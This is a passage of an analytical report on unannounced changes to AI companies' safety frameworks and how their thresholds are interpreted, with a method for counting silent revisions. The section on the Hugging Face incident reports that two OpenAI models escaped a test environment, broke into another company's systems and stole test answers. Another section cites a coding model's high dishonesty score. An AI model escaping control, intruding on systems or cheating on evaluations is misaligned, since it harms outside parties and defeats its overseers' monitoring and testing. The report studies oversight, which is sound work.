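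Zhu describes the older texts as "withdrawn", which sounds more deliberate than the evidence shows. They would also be unavailable there if the portal displayed only the current file, and people may have saved private copies. But Samadi (2026) notes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that Anthropic's RSP page links to earlier versions. It would be strange for the company to preserve earlier versions of its voluntary policy but not of the policy it wrote for regulators.

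When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised the California law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Nothing in the changelog shows that Anthropic abandoned any commitments. The tiers may have become stricter in March, but readers have to rely on the company's own account of what it changed.

### Where the security audits went

The missing texts also make it harder to follow commitments that Anthropic moved out of the RSP. Anthropic set out detailed expectations for audits of its security in version 2.2, from May 2025, but dropped the passage in version 3.0. Zhu found the closest surviving text in the July 2026 compliance framework.

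| Part of the commitment | RSP 2.2 | Compliance framework 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Anthropic will develop audit plans, and "expects" them to include certain checks | Anthropic describes testing and review as its current practice |
| What reviewers check | Threat models, risk assessments and a sample of security controls | Security controls |
| Who attacks the defences | Independent, well-known experts with recognised results in competitive challenges | No stated qualifications for those who do the penetration testing |
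| Who gets the findings | Management, "on an appropriate cadence" | No named recipient, but Anthropic uses the insights to improve security |

Anthropic now promises much less, although the new wording is more binding. Under Zhu's rules, a present-tense statement such as "security controls are regularly tested" is as binding as "must", while "we expect" is a step weaker. But Anthropic could satisfy the new text with a yearly review of its passwords and firewalls, without asking anyone independent to check whether it had identified the right attackers to defend against.

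The compliance framework also mentions "third party risk assessments". In the security industry, this phrase usually means checking the risks from a company's suppliers, so it may not refer to a replacement for the independent checks on Anthropic's own assessments.

Zhu first coded the audit commitment as removed, then as relocated because of this passage in the compliance framework. "Relocated" seems generous, because the framework includes independent review but omits most of the details that had made it demanding. Anthropic's long account of version 3.0 never connects the two documents, so a reader of the RSP would have had no reason to look for the audits elsewhere. Zhu counts eight relocations in the collection, including some to sections of recommendations that don't bind the company. Developers did not fully announce six of the eight.

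It is also impossible to confirm that the replacement passage existed when Anthropic removed the audit commitment from the RSP in February 2026, because the only copy of the compliance framework Zhu could retrieve dates from July. Anthropic's changelog lists no specific change to the security section, so if the log is complete, the passage was probably there from December. In that case, the framework already contained a shorter commitment in February, and Anthropic deleted the detailed one from the RSP rather than moving it.

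Anthropic may well still carry out the old audits. In version 3.4 of the RSP, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". It adds that specifics may change but its measures will stay at least as robust. An outsider who could once have asked for evidence of a sampling-based audit would now have to argue about whether such an audit is one of the noteworthy controls.

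### A voluntary policy and a legal one

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, objects to this arrangement. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that Anthropic could have used the RSP to comply with California's law. Instead, it wrote a "significantly thinner" document with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Gallagher calls this a "dual-track system", in which only the vague commitments are legally binding, not the detailed ones.

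If this description is right, the document that the law covers never contained Anthropic's promise to pause, so Anthropic could drop the promise in February 2026 without weakening that document. Gallagher also argues that auditing can't fix the problem, since an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed a framework "designed to be easy to pass".

Anthropic says it keeps the RSP separate from its compliance framework so that the RSP can stay focused on its most important measures for the most severe risks, without growing to cover every legal obligation. The two documents also use different definitions. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while California's law attaches specific thresholds to such terms. When it announced the compliance framework, Anthropic said the RSP would continue to describe what it considers best practice, even where this goes further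 than the law requires.

This has some merit, because a company that could face penalties for missing any goal in its safety policy would have a strong reason to set easier goals. The compliance framework is also broader than the RSP in at least one respect. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, it covers cyberattacks, for which the RSP has no threshold, so someone who read only the RSP would underestimate what Anthropic has said it will assess.

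But Anthropic's reason doesn't explain what happened to the security audits. If the voluntary policy is supposed to go further than the legal one, it should contain the more demanding promise, yet Anthropic deleted that promise from it and kept only a weaker version in the legal document. Gallagher's claim that the compliance framework had no binding safeguards is harder to assess. The article seems to date from spring 2026, when version 1 or 1.1 would have been current, and neither text was on the portal when Zhu looked.

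OpenAI now has two documents as well. It published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, thirteen months after version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. According to Samadi, the new document relates OpenAI's safety work to California's law and the EU's rules. It introduces reports on the safety and security of models, triggers for updating those reports, and a role for outside experts. The older framework still sets out how OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

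This raises the same question about which document contains OpenAI's real commitments, but there is no sign yet that OpenAI has used the governance framework to move commitments out of the Preparedness Framework. It hasn't issued a new version of the Preparedness Framework since publishing the governance framework, so Zhu's comparisons contain no commitment that moved between them. The role for outside experts doesn't show that OpenAI has restored its 2023 promise on outside access, because OpenAI may be able to choose which experts to consult. Version 3 of the Preparedness Framework will be the real test, and anyone checking it for a missing commitment will have to search both documents.

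## How a threshold can move while its text stays the same

The wording of a policy settles only part of a threshold. Staff also have to choose a test, decide what score counts as reaching the threshold, and work out what the rule means for a particular model. A company can change any of these decisions without editing its policy, so comparing every version of the text would not reveal the change.

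### From a definition to a score

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful vulnerabilities. No test measures bottlenecks directly, so staff run automated tests of related skills and decide beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. The framework doesn't list the cybersecurity tests or the scores. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation.

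The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI's February 2026 report on its new coding model, shows how much a result can depend on the choice of tests. One of its three cybersecurity tests, Cyber Range, measures whether a model can carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI had just added four scenarios to the eleven older ones. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, solved eight of the older scenarios and none of the new ones, so it scored 73% on the old set and 53% on the full set. If the pass mark had been 60%, the model would have passed on the old set and failed on the full set.

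The counting rule also affects whether a model passes. OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at a scenario and counted one success as a pass. A model with a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If OpenAI had required eight successes, the same model would almost never pass. Requiring only one success is suitably cautious for measuring danger, and using harder scenarios keeps the test useful as models improve. But OpenAI could reverse either choice without changing the framework's text.

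### OpenAI's autonomy condition

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass all three tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it treated the model as High. Critics didn't dispute that decision, but they objected to how OpenAI interpreted the safeguards that were supposed to follow.

A table in OpenAI's framework lists the risks at each threshold in one column and the safeguards in another. At the High threshold for cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". This means OpenAI must guard against a model that acts against its developers' intentions while employees use it widely. The safeguards column attaches no condition about autonomy to this requirement.

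The risks column does mention long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It describes how a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring and other controls "in conjunction with" this ability. OpenAI read that phrase as also limiting which models need the safeguards. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that it would make this clearer in future versions.

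| Model rated High in cybersecurity | Safeguards column read alone | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Has long-range autonomy | Misalignment safeguards required | Required |
| Lacks long-range autonomy | Required | Not required |
| Nobody can measure its autonomy well | Required | Not required without evidence of autonomy |

GPT-5.3-Codex was close to the last row. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI thought the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in another test run by the security company Irregular.

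OpenAI may therefore have been right about the model, but it handled uncertainty oddly. It applied safeguards because it was unsure about the model's cybersecurity skills, yet left some of them out because it lacked evidence about the model's autonomy.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's AI safety law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the accusation and was confident that it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model. When the rule was new, at least one outside reader had understood it much as the critics did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness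 Framework*, a post about the April 2025 version, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards.

OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. A second table, on research topics, lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is also rated High in any tracked area, so OpenAI had this combination in mind. But if the safeguards always depended on autonomy, the separate line under cybersecurity would add little.

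The framework also allows for OpenAI's argument, since staff can defend their safeguards against misalignment by showing that a model lacks the autonomy to cause harm. If the requirement had applied, OpenAI could still have made this case, but in a report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. It couldn't have relied on its existing monitoring, which it said wasn't adequate for such a report. On balance, the critics' reading is better.

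### Changing a rule and changing its reading

OpenAI narrowed the trigger for its safeguards through a note in one model's system card. If it had instead published a new version of the framework with "if the model has long-range autonomy" added to the safeguards column, anyone comparing the two versions would have seen the change, and Zhu's method would have counted the commitment as weakened. Because OpenAI didn't revise the framework, there was no changelog in which to announce the change and no second version to compare.

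That doesn't prove OpenAI changed its mind. A critic would need evidence that the company once understood the rule differently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity, so the company had never had to apply the rule before. It may always have meant what it now says it meant. Critics can still fairly complain that OpenAI promised more in writing than it was willing to do, but that is a different charge from secretly rewriting the promise.

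The difference also affects how people will date the change. If OpenAI adds the autonomy condition to the next version of its policy, it might describe the addition in the changelog as a clarification, and people comparing the texts would date the narrower rule to that version. But OpenAI has applied the rule since February 2026, which readers would know only from following the system cards. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI used its High cybersecurity safeguards, also has a section on misalignment and internal deployment.

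### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. They reportedly worked on their own for days.

This made the autonomy condition much harder to rely on. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asking "so where are the safeguards now". Even on the critics' reading, the disputed rule might not have covered these models, because a test run may not count as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI could also settle the meaning of that phrase without changing the text.

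OpenAI then tightened its practice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement depends on the model's capability and does not need a separate finding about autonomy. OpenAI made this change before it rewrote the framework, so someone who read only the policy would have missed it too.

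Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

The incident also started an argument about the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given a general goal. Johnston told Nolan that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, but conceded that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about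 whether the models met the definition.

In September, the company gave a clearer idea of how it interprets the definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names Astra, which had no part in the incident, as the first model the company has rated Critical. That implies OpenAI had not given this rating to the models that attacked Hugging Face. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. These results are probably the best public guide to where the threshold lies, and they came more than sixteen months after OpenAI published the definition.

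### xAI's exception for a coding model

xAI's limit on dishonesty, which it later replaced with a qualitative criterion, should have left less room for argument because it had a number. As Gallagher describes the August 2025 policy, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply.

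If xAI had raised the limit to 75%, anyone comparing the two policies would have noticed. But the company could keep the 50% figure and still release the same model by deciding that the rule did not cover that model.

xAI's argument has some merit. MASK tests what a model says under pressure, which may not reveal much about a coding tool. OpenAI made a similar point in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, doubting that tests of harmful conversation reflected the real risks of a coding model. But Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on a computer than when it only answers questions. Programmers also rely on coding tools to report honestly what they have changed and whether it works. And xAI was probably already testing the model when it published the limit, so it could have exempted coding models in the policy and let people respond.

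xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but presumably means dishonesty, since the article places it just below the limit. A result so close to the line depends heavily on the details of the test. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the score by about three points in either direction, so a second run might have put the model over 50%. xAI would then have had to decide which run counted, or whether to average them. A policy that gives only the 50% limit doesn't answer that question.

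### Google's Deep Think upgrade

Google's case is about which model the company had tested. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

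The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had also run further safety tests, and that these had shown the upgrade was "safe to launch".

A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project inferred that the new Deep Think had probably been running on that model all along. If so, people had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing and the jump in the score make this plausible, but Gallagher quotes nothing from Google that confirms it.

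Google's reading of the rule is questionable even if its account of the model is correct. A score 2.7 times as high looks like a material increase in performance, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of the upgrade because it compares Deep Think, a special reasoning mode, with the standard model rather than with the previous version of Deep Think. Scores on abstract puzzles are also little evidence of dangerous skills such as weapons design.

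Google's second answer is a better defense than its first. As Gallagher quotes it, the commitment is to carry out evaluations. If Google did that before launch, it may have kept the promise, and the remaining complaint is that outsiders couldn't see the results. But then it is unclear why the spokesperson first relied on the older tests.

The difficulty comes partly from the word "model", which can mean either the trained weights or the product that people use. OpenAI's framework deals with this more directly by also covering significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as an important new feature, if they mean that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Under a rule like that, Google would have had to argue that the old evaluations were still good enough for the new mode, not just that the underlying model was the same.

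### Anthropic's placeholder tasks and a withdrawn accusation

Anthropic's first policy set the threshold for autonomous replication at 50% success on tasks listed in an appendix. The appendix described five tasks as examples and placeholders, and Anthropic expected them to change substantially. The five were meant to represent a wider class of simpler steps towards replication that would take a human expert two to eight hours.

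When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it disclosed that its most recent evaluations had already replaced the placeholders. It conceded that "an ambiguity in the previous policy" could mean it should have updated the policy too. It believed the new tests were a stronger measure of the same class of tasks, and promised to clarify ambiguities proactively in future. Without this disclosure, readers comparing policy versions could not have known that Anthropic had changed the test tasks while version 1.0 was still in force.

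*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the critical post about version 2.0, originally made the stronger charge that Anthropic had mislabelled a "red line" as a "yellow line" in its evaluation report for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic used "red line" for a dangerous level of ability and "yellow line" for a lower test score at which it could no longer rule out that level. The critic thought the 2023 policy had made 50% on the tasks a red line. If so, the new label turned a score that settled whether a model was dangerous into one that left room for judgement. The critic wrote "I would call this a lie", but added that people at Anthropic genuinely seemed not to understand the problem.

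An Anthropic employee replied that the two documents only used different terms, but the critic wasn't convinced. Another commenter then found that the policy's main text and appendix didn't quite match. The main text referred to "the tasks", as if the list were final, while the appendix made clear that the list stood for a wider class. The red line was success on half of that wider class, while the yellow line in the report used only a set of five tasks, so Anthropic had not clearly relabelled the threshold. The critic answered "Mea culpa", withdrew the charge and kept the original text in a footnote.

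The commenter still had a valid criticism, which was that Anthropic had either chosen a poor warning test or used unusually easy tasks without mentioning it. A yellow line should be easier to reach than the red line, so that it gives a warning, but five tasks drawn from the same class as the red line aren't necessarily any easier. A model that could do 60% of all such tasks would have passed the red line, yet it would have about a one in three chance of passing no more than two of five chosen at random, and Anthropic would then miss it. Anthropic reduced this risk by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model with a 20% chance on each attempt would pass the task 89% of the time.

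The mistake is easy to make. The critic had the right two documents and noticed a real difference between them, but mistook a change of label for a change of threshold. The passage that settled the question was in an appendix. Checking the rest of OpenAI's framework in the same way mostly supports the accusation, because it contains little evidence that the misalignment safeguards depend on autonomy. A company's claim that its policy was ambiguous can be an excuse or a fair description, and the only way to find out which is to read every passage that bears on the rule.

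### The records to compare

An outsider should start with the version of the policy, including its footnotes and appendices, that was in force when the company released the model. Which other records to check depends on which part of the threshold may have moved.

| What may have moved | Records to compare | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The test or pass mark | System cards for this model and the one before it, and evaluation or risk reports | New or dropped tasks, more attempts, a different scoring rule |
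| The meaning of a word | Notes in system cards, replies to journalists, companion documents | "Our intended meaning", or a condition missing from the policy |
| The models that the rule covers | Model cards and statements at release | Exceptions for coding models, modes or internal use |
| The model that staff actually tested | Model cards and release dates | A new product that relies on an older model's results |
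| A judgement about what a model can do | Incident reports and later risk reports | Behaviour that an earlier report had treated as unlikely |

Dates matter for all of these because people have a chance to object if a company publishes a note before it knows a model's results. OpenAI published its note on autonomy in the same document as the results that the note affected.

A company can also interpret the same policy text differently in a companion document. If OpenAI explains a safeguard differently in its Frontier Governance Framework, an outsider needs to know which explanation OpenAI followed for a given model.

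Some of the evidence never becomes public. The safeguards section of OpenAI's system card summarizes a longer internal report. Gallagher could report nothing about Google's additional evaluations of Deep Think except a spokesperson's assurance that they had confirmed the model was safe.

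## How outsiders detect and count unannounced changes

Outsiders can find changes to a framework's wording more easily than changes in how staff apply it, because both versions of the wording were public at some point and someone may have kept a copy. Once they find an edit, they still have to work out whether it changed a promise and whether the company told its readers. Several groups track these policies, but most do only part of this work.

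### Saving the right files

Outsiders first need to list every version of a policy. Zhu started from each developer's own pages and announcements, then checked the dates of the Internet Archive's saved copies. Zhu used other people's trackers only as leads. Zhu also did not infer a missing version from a gap in the numbering, which was sensible because Meta's first public version was 1.1.

The resulting collection has 43 framework files. Thirty-one are labelled versions, nine replaced earlier files under the same label, and three are Korean-language texts from Naver. Fourteen files in the wider collection, which includes companion documents, came from the Internet Archive. These include the original files for Meta's version 1.1 and OpenAI's version 2, which the companies had since replaced.

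For each file, Zhu recorded a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character in the file produces a completely different hash. The hashes of Meta's two files labelled 1.1 begin with 9fa301d and 8f88ef3, so two people can check in seconds whether they are arguing about the same document. A hash can't show who published a file or when. To establish that, an outsider needs a dated copy from an archive that neither the company nor its critics control, such as the Internet Archive.

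A new hash doesn't necessarily mean that a company has changed its commitments. OpenAI's replacement file from June 2025 has a different hash from the April original, but the text differs only in punctuation and a duplicated passage. Web pages cause even more false alarms. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that monitors companies' policies, recorded a new hash for the page about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 5 September, after the word "Loading…" disappeared and a note appeared about a video that the browser couldn't play. It had recorded another update in August because OpenAI featured a different article at the bottom of the page.

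Missing a real change is more serious than raising a false alarm. OpenAI's framework is in a separate document that the web page links to. If OpenAI replaced that document at the same address, the hash of the page would stay the same, and a monitor that checked only the page would report no change.

Saving the web page about a policy instead of the policy itself can also confuse readers about what the policy contains. ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic admits to late and incomplete evaluations. The passage comes from Anthropic's web page about its policy, where it appears under October 2024, but ConductAtlas presents it as an excerpt from the policy and gives the document's date as August 2026. ConductAtlas does warn that a model wrote the accompanying analysis and that no person had read it.

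GESIS, a German social science institute, has a better way to reduce false alarms when monitoring online platforms. Its software compares only the relevant section of each page and treats a return to a recent state as a display quirk, not a new edit. It also logs failed captures, because a month of failures might otherwise look like a month without changes.

### Matching old promises with new ones

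Once an outsider has both files, ordinary software can mark the words that differ. This works well for a small revision but badly for a rewrite, because the software may mark a moved paragraph as a deletion in one place and an addition in another. Zhu therefore compares commitments rather than words. The coder lists every commitment in the older version and looks for the passage in the newer version that covers the same subject, even if the company has moved or renumbered it. The coder then searches the newer version for commitments that have no counterpart in the older one.

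Starting with the older text matters because someone who reads only the new one can't notice what is missing.

Each commitment then counts as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added or relocated. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or in a section of recommendations that doesn't bind the company.

It isn't always obvious which passages in two versions of a policy correspond. Zhu first coded OpenAI's 2023 promise on access for outside researchers and governments as removed, having found no counterpart in version 2 of the company's framework. Three later passes by a language model all matched the promise with the clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, so Zhu changed the code to "weakened". The silent revision rate stayed the same, because OpenAI hadn't mentioned the change either way, but a count of abandoned promises would have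 changed.

Zhu matches Anthropic's old promise to pause training until its security was ready with the 2026 promise to delay development when the company is clearly ahead of its competitors. These promises have even less in common, because they apply in very different circumstances. Another reader could reasonably have counted the old promise as removed and the new one as added, making two material changes instead of one.

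Under Zhu's rule, a sentence counts as a commitment only if its subject is the company or one of its named roles, and it either uses a verb such as "will", "aim" or "may" or describes a practice in the present tense. This excludes descriptions of risks, definitions of terms and reports of past tests. Read strictly, it would also exclude many capability thresholds, since a sentence about what a model can do often doesn't mention the company. But Zhu has a separate category for triggers and thresholds and traces some of these thresholds, including Google DeepMind's for faster AI research. The grammatical rule is therefore better read as a guide to ordinary promises than as a complete test.

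### Deciding what is material

A change is material if it alters any of six features of a commitment, such as its scope or trigger. To judge one of them, how strongly the commitment binds, Zhu uses a ladder with four steps:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain statement of current practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Changing "will test" to "expects to test" is material, but changing it to "must test" is not. The ladder is easy to apply, but it misses changes to scope, responsibility and consequences, which according to Zhu account for most of the material changes in the collection. For example, if a company says it "will" test every model and later says it "will" test only its largest ones, the promise is just as firm but covers much less.

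Zhu also considered counting every edit, which would have given a corrected typo the same weight as a deleted safeguard. Another option was to score each version against a list of good practices, but this would have measured the quality of the whole framework and missed changes to any promise outside the list.

The full coding sheet has 710 rows, each with the relevant text from both versions and a reason for the code. The coder has to trace each promise again at every revision, so the same promise can take up several rows. For example, a promise that xAI kept through all four of its revisions would have four rows. About three-quarters of the rows start from a commitment in an earlier version, and nearly all the others record additions.

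The rows come from twelve of the nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu left out the five pairs with a redline, Anthropic's move from version 2.0 to 2.1, and Google DeepMind's move from 1.0 to 2.0. The twelve pairs include the largest rewrites.

### Checking what the company told its readers

The coder then checks every material change against the company's account of that revision and gives it one of four codes.

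| Code | What the account tells a reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | This commitment changed, and in which direction | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Partially announced | Something changed in this commitment or its class, but not what or in which direction | Google DeepMind "sharpened" its capability levels |
| Silent | Nothing that would lead a reader to this commitment | OpenAI weakened its promise on outside access |
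| No account | The company published no explanation of the revision | xAI weakened its promise of external red-teaming |

A change counts as announced only if the company describes it in the same revision that makes it. Anthropic loosened its promise to define ASL-4 tests in advance in one version of its policy but admitted this only in the changelog for the next, so the change counts as unannounced. This standard is strict but fair, since people may have relied on a wrong impression of the policy for months.

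### What the existing monitors cover

The Midas Project's Watchtower is the monitor closest in subject to Zhu's study. Its staff log edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits. They also look for violations, as Gallagher explains, so they can catch cases that comparing texts would miss. OpenAI's autonomy condition, Google's Deep Think upgrade and xAI's exception for a coding model all appear on Watchtower, although none involved an edit to a framework. Zhu excludes system cards and model cards, where companies often explain how they applied a rule, so these cases wouldn't appear in that study.

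A log of unannounced edits doesn't show how many changes a company did announce. A company with five entries might have failed to announce five of its six changes, or five of a hundred. Watchtower has no measure that distinguishes these cases.

Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms, is much better equipped to save files. Its collection of policies from major generative AI companies covers 56 documents from 12 services. Its software has checked them twice a day since 11 November 2025, so it could date a replaced file to within about twelve hours. That precision would help in a case like xAI's August 2025 framework, which the company changed after two days.

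However, Open Terms Archive describes the collection's purpose as showing how AI companies "regulate the use of their products". The Platform Governance Archive, the University of Bremen team that maintains it, writes about subjects such as terms of service, privacy policies and rules for developers. These documents mostly cover what customers may do, while a safety framework sets out what the company itself will do. Neither group mentions safety frameworks when describing the collection, so it may not catch a changed threshold.

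This gap would probably not be difficult to fill. Open Terms Archive also hosts a collection that any volunteer can contribute to, and its records begin on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published the first framework. If volunteers had added the policy files as they came out, the archive would now have most of the versions that Zhu later had to look for.

METR's index helps people find out which frameworks exist and when companies published or updated them. METR hopes this will encourage comparison, but doesn't compare the frameworks itself. A new date may prompt a reader to check a framework again, but it doesn't show what changed. If a company replaces a file and keeps the old label, the date may not change either.

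METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes what the policies contain, and its December edition reflects some developers' updates. The report is useful for seeing what the industry agrees on but too general for finding most revisions. In the first edition, for instance, METR noted that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, which would still be true of Google DeepMind's policy after the company raised its threshold for faster AI research.

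In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, with quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. They also discussed revisions that had made commitments weaker or less specific, and observed that without changelogs, outsiders can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation.

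Repeating this scoring after every revision would still miss some changes. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company might raise a threshold and keep its score. A stronger rule could also offset a weaker one in the total. Scores go out of date quickly, too. Anthropic rewrote its framework less than three months after the study appeared, so the 34% applies to a policy the company no longer follows.

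None of these groups systematically checks each changed commitment against the company's own account of the revision. Zhu cites a far larger comparison of policies from 2021, in which Amos and colleagues studied more than a million privacy policies from the Internet Archive. Zhu adds a comparison with what each company told its readers.

### Two versions of the silent revision rate

Once the coding is finished, the M material changes in a revision divide into A announced changes, P partially announced changes and S silent ones, so M = A + P + S.

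- Strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M
- Lenient rate = S ÷ M

The strict rate counts a vaguely announced change as unannounced, and the lenient rate counts it as announced. The two rates differ by P ÷ M, the share of changes that the company announced only in part.

Zhu, for example, traced 41 commitments from OpenAI's 2023 framework to version 2. OpenAI retained nine of them, strengthened two, and weakened, removed or relocated the other 30. It also added ten, making 42 material changes (2 + 30 + 10). Additions count because readers need to learn about them too, so a company can be "silent" about an improvement.

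OpenAI announced 18 of the 42 changes, partially announced 14, and did not identify the other ten.

- Strict rate = (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 24 ÷ 42 = 0.57
- Lenient rate = 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24

Someone relying on OpenAI's changelog and announcement would therefore have had a clear account of fewer than half of the changes, and would have known roughly where to look for another third.

### The margin of uncertainty

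With only 42 changes, a few different decisions by whoever wrote the changelog would have moved the rate noticeably. Zhu expresses this uncertainty with a 95% Wilson interval. If p is the rate, n is the number of changes and z is 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For OpenAI's strict rate, p is 0.571 and n is 42.

- The first two terms are 0.571 + 0.046 = 0.617.
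- The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(0.00583 + 0.00054) = 0.156.
- The divisor is 1 + 0.091 = 1.091.
- The lower limit is (0.617 − 0.156) ÷ 1.091 = 0.42.
- The upper limit is (0.617 + 0.156) ÷ 1.091 = 0.71.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here, 0.42 to 0.72. It is less accurate when there are fewer changes and the rate is closer to 0 or 1. Microsoft's revision had 21 material changes, of which 18 were silent or partially announced, and the simple formula puts the upper limit slightly above 1. The Wilson limits for Microsoft are 0.65 and 0.95.

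The 42 changes are all the changes that Zhu's method found in OpenAI's revision, not a sample of them. If the coding is right, the strict rate for this revision is exactly 24 out of 42. The interval describes how much that rate might have varied if the same process of revising and explaining the framework had turned out a little differently.

The interval also assumes that the changes were independent, which they probably weren't. One person at OpenAI may have written a single line to cover several related edits, so that they all got the same code. If so, the interval understates the uncertainty. It also doesn't account for coding mistakes.

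### Where judgement enters

The strict rate depends on how finely the coder divides a passage. Suppose one of OpenAI's ten silent changes had affected a paragraph with four requirements. Counting each requirement separately would raise the rate to 27 ÷ 45, or 0.60. Splitting an announced change in the same way instead would lower it to 24 ÷ 45, or 0.53.

These effects may not cancel out. Companies tend to describe changes by theme, so when a coder divides the text more finely, a general description leaves more individual changes unexplained. As a check, Zhu also calculates the rate for whole sections, counting a section as announced if the company announced any change in it. This favors the company, since it could announce one change in a section and omit several others.

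Zhu's distinction between "including" and "for example" won't settle every case involving a list. In its March 2025 replacement file, Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g." in its explanation of what makes a catastrophic outcome "net new". This turned a complete list of the ways an outcome could be new into a list of examples. The edit arguably broadened the definition, because an outcome could now qualify in a way Meta hadn't listed, but Zhu judged the edit not material.

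Google DeepMind's research threshold was an easier case because the company replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates" as well as deleting an example. Zhu could therefore count the change without deciding how much the example had mattered.

The hardest judgement is whether a general announcement gives enough notice of a change. Zhu counts a change as announced if the company names a class of commitments that readers could find, such as the requirements for ASL-3 safeguards, and states a direction that matches the change. If the direction is missing or doesn't match, Zhu counts the change as only partially announced.

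Each rate depends on a different part of this judgement. If a more generous coder counted five of OpenAI's 14 partial announcements as announced, the strict rate would fall from 0.57 to 0.45 and the lenient rate would stay at 0.24. If a harsher coder counted the same five as unannounced, the lenient rate would rise to 0.36 and the strict rate would stay at 0.57. Anyone quoting a single figure should therefore state which rate it is. Zhu used language models for much of the coding and tested how often they agreed. Their agreement matters most for these borderline cases.

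### Redlines and missing accounts

If a company publishes a redline with a revision, Zhu sets the rate of unannounced changes to zero without tracing individual commitments, because the redline marks every edit.

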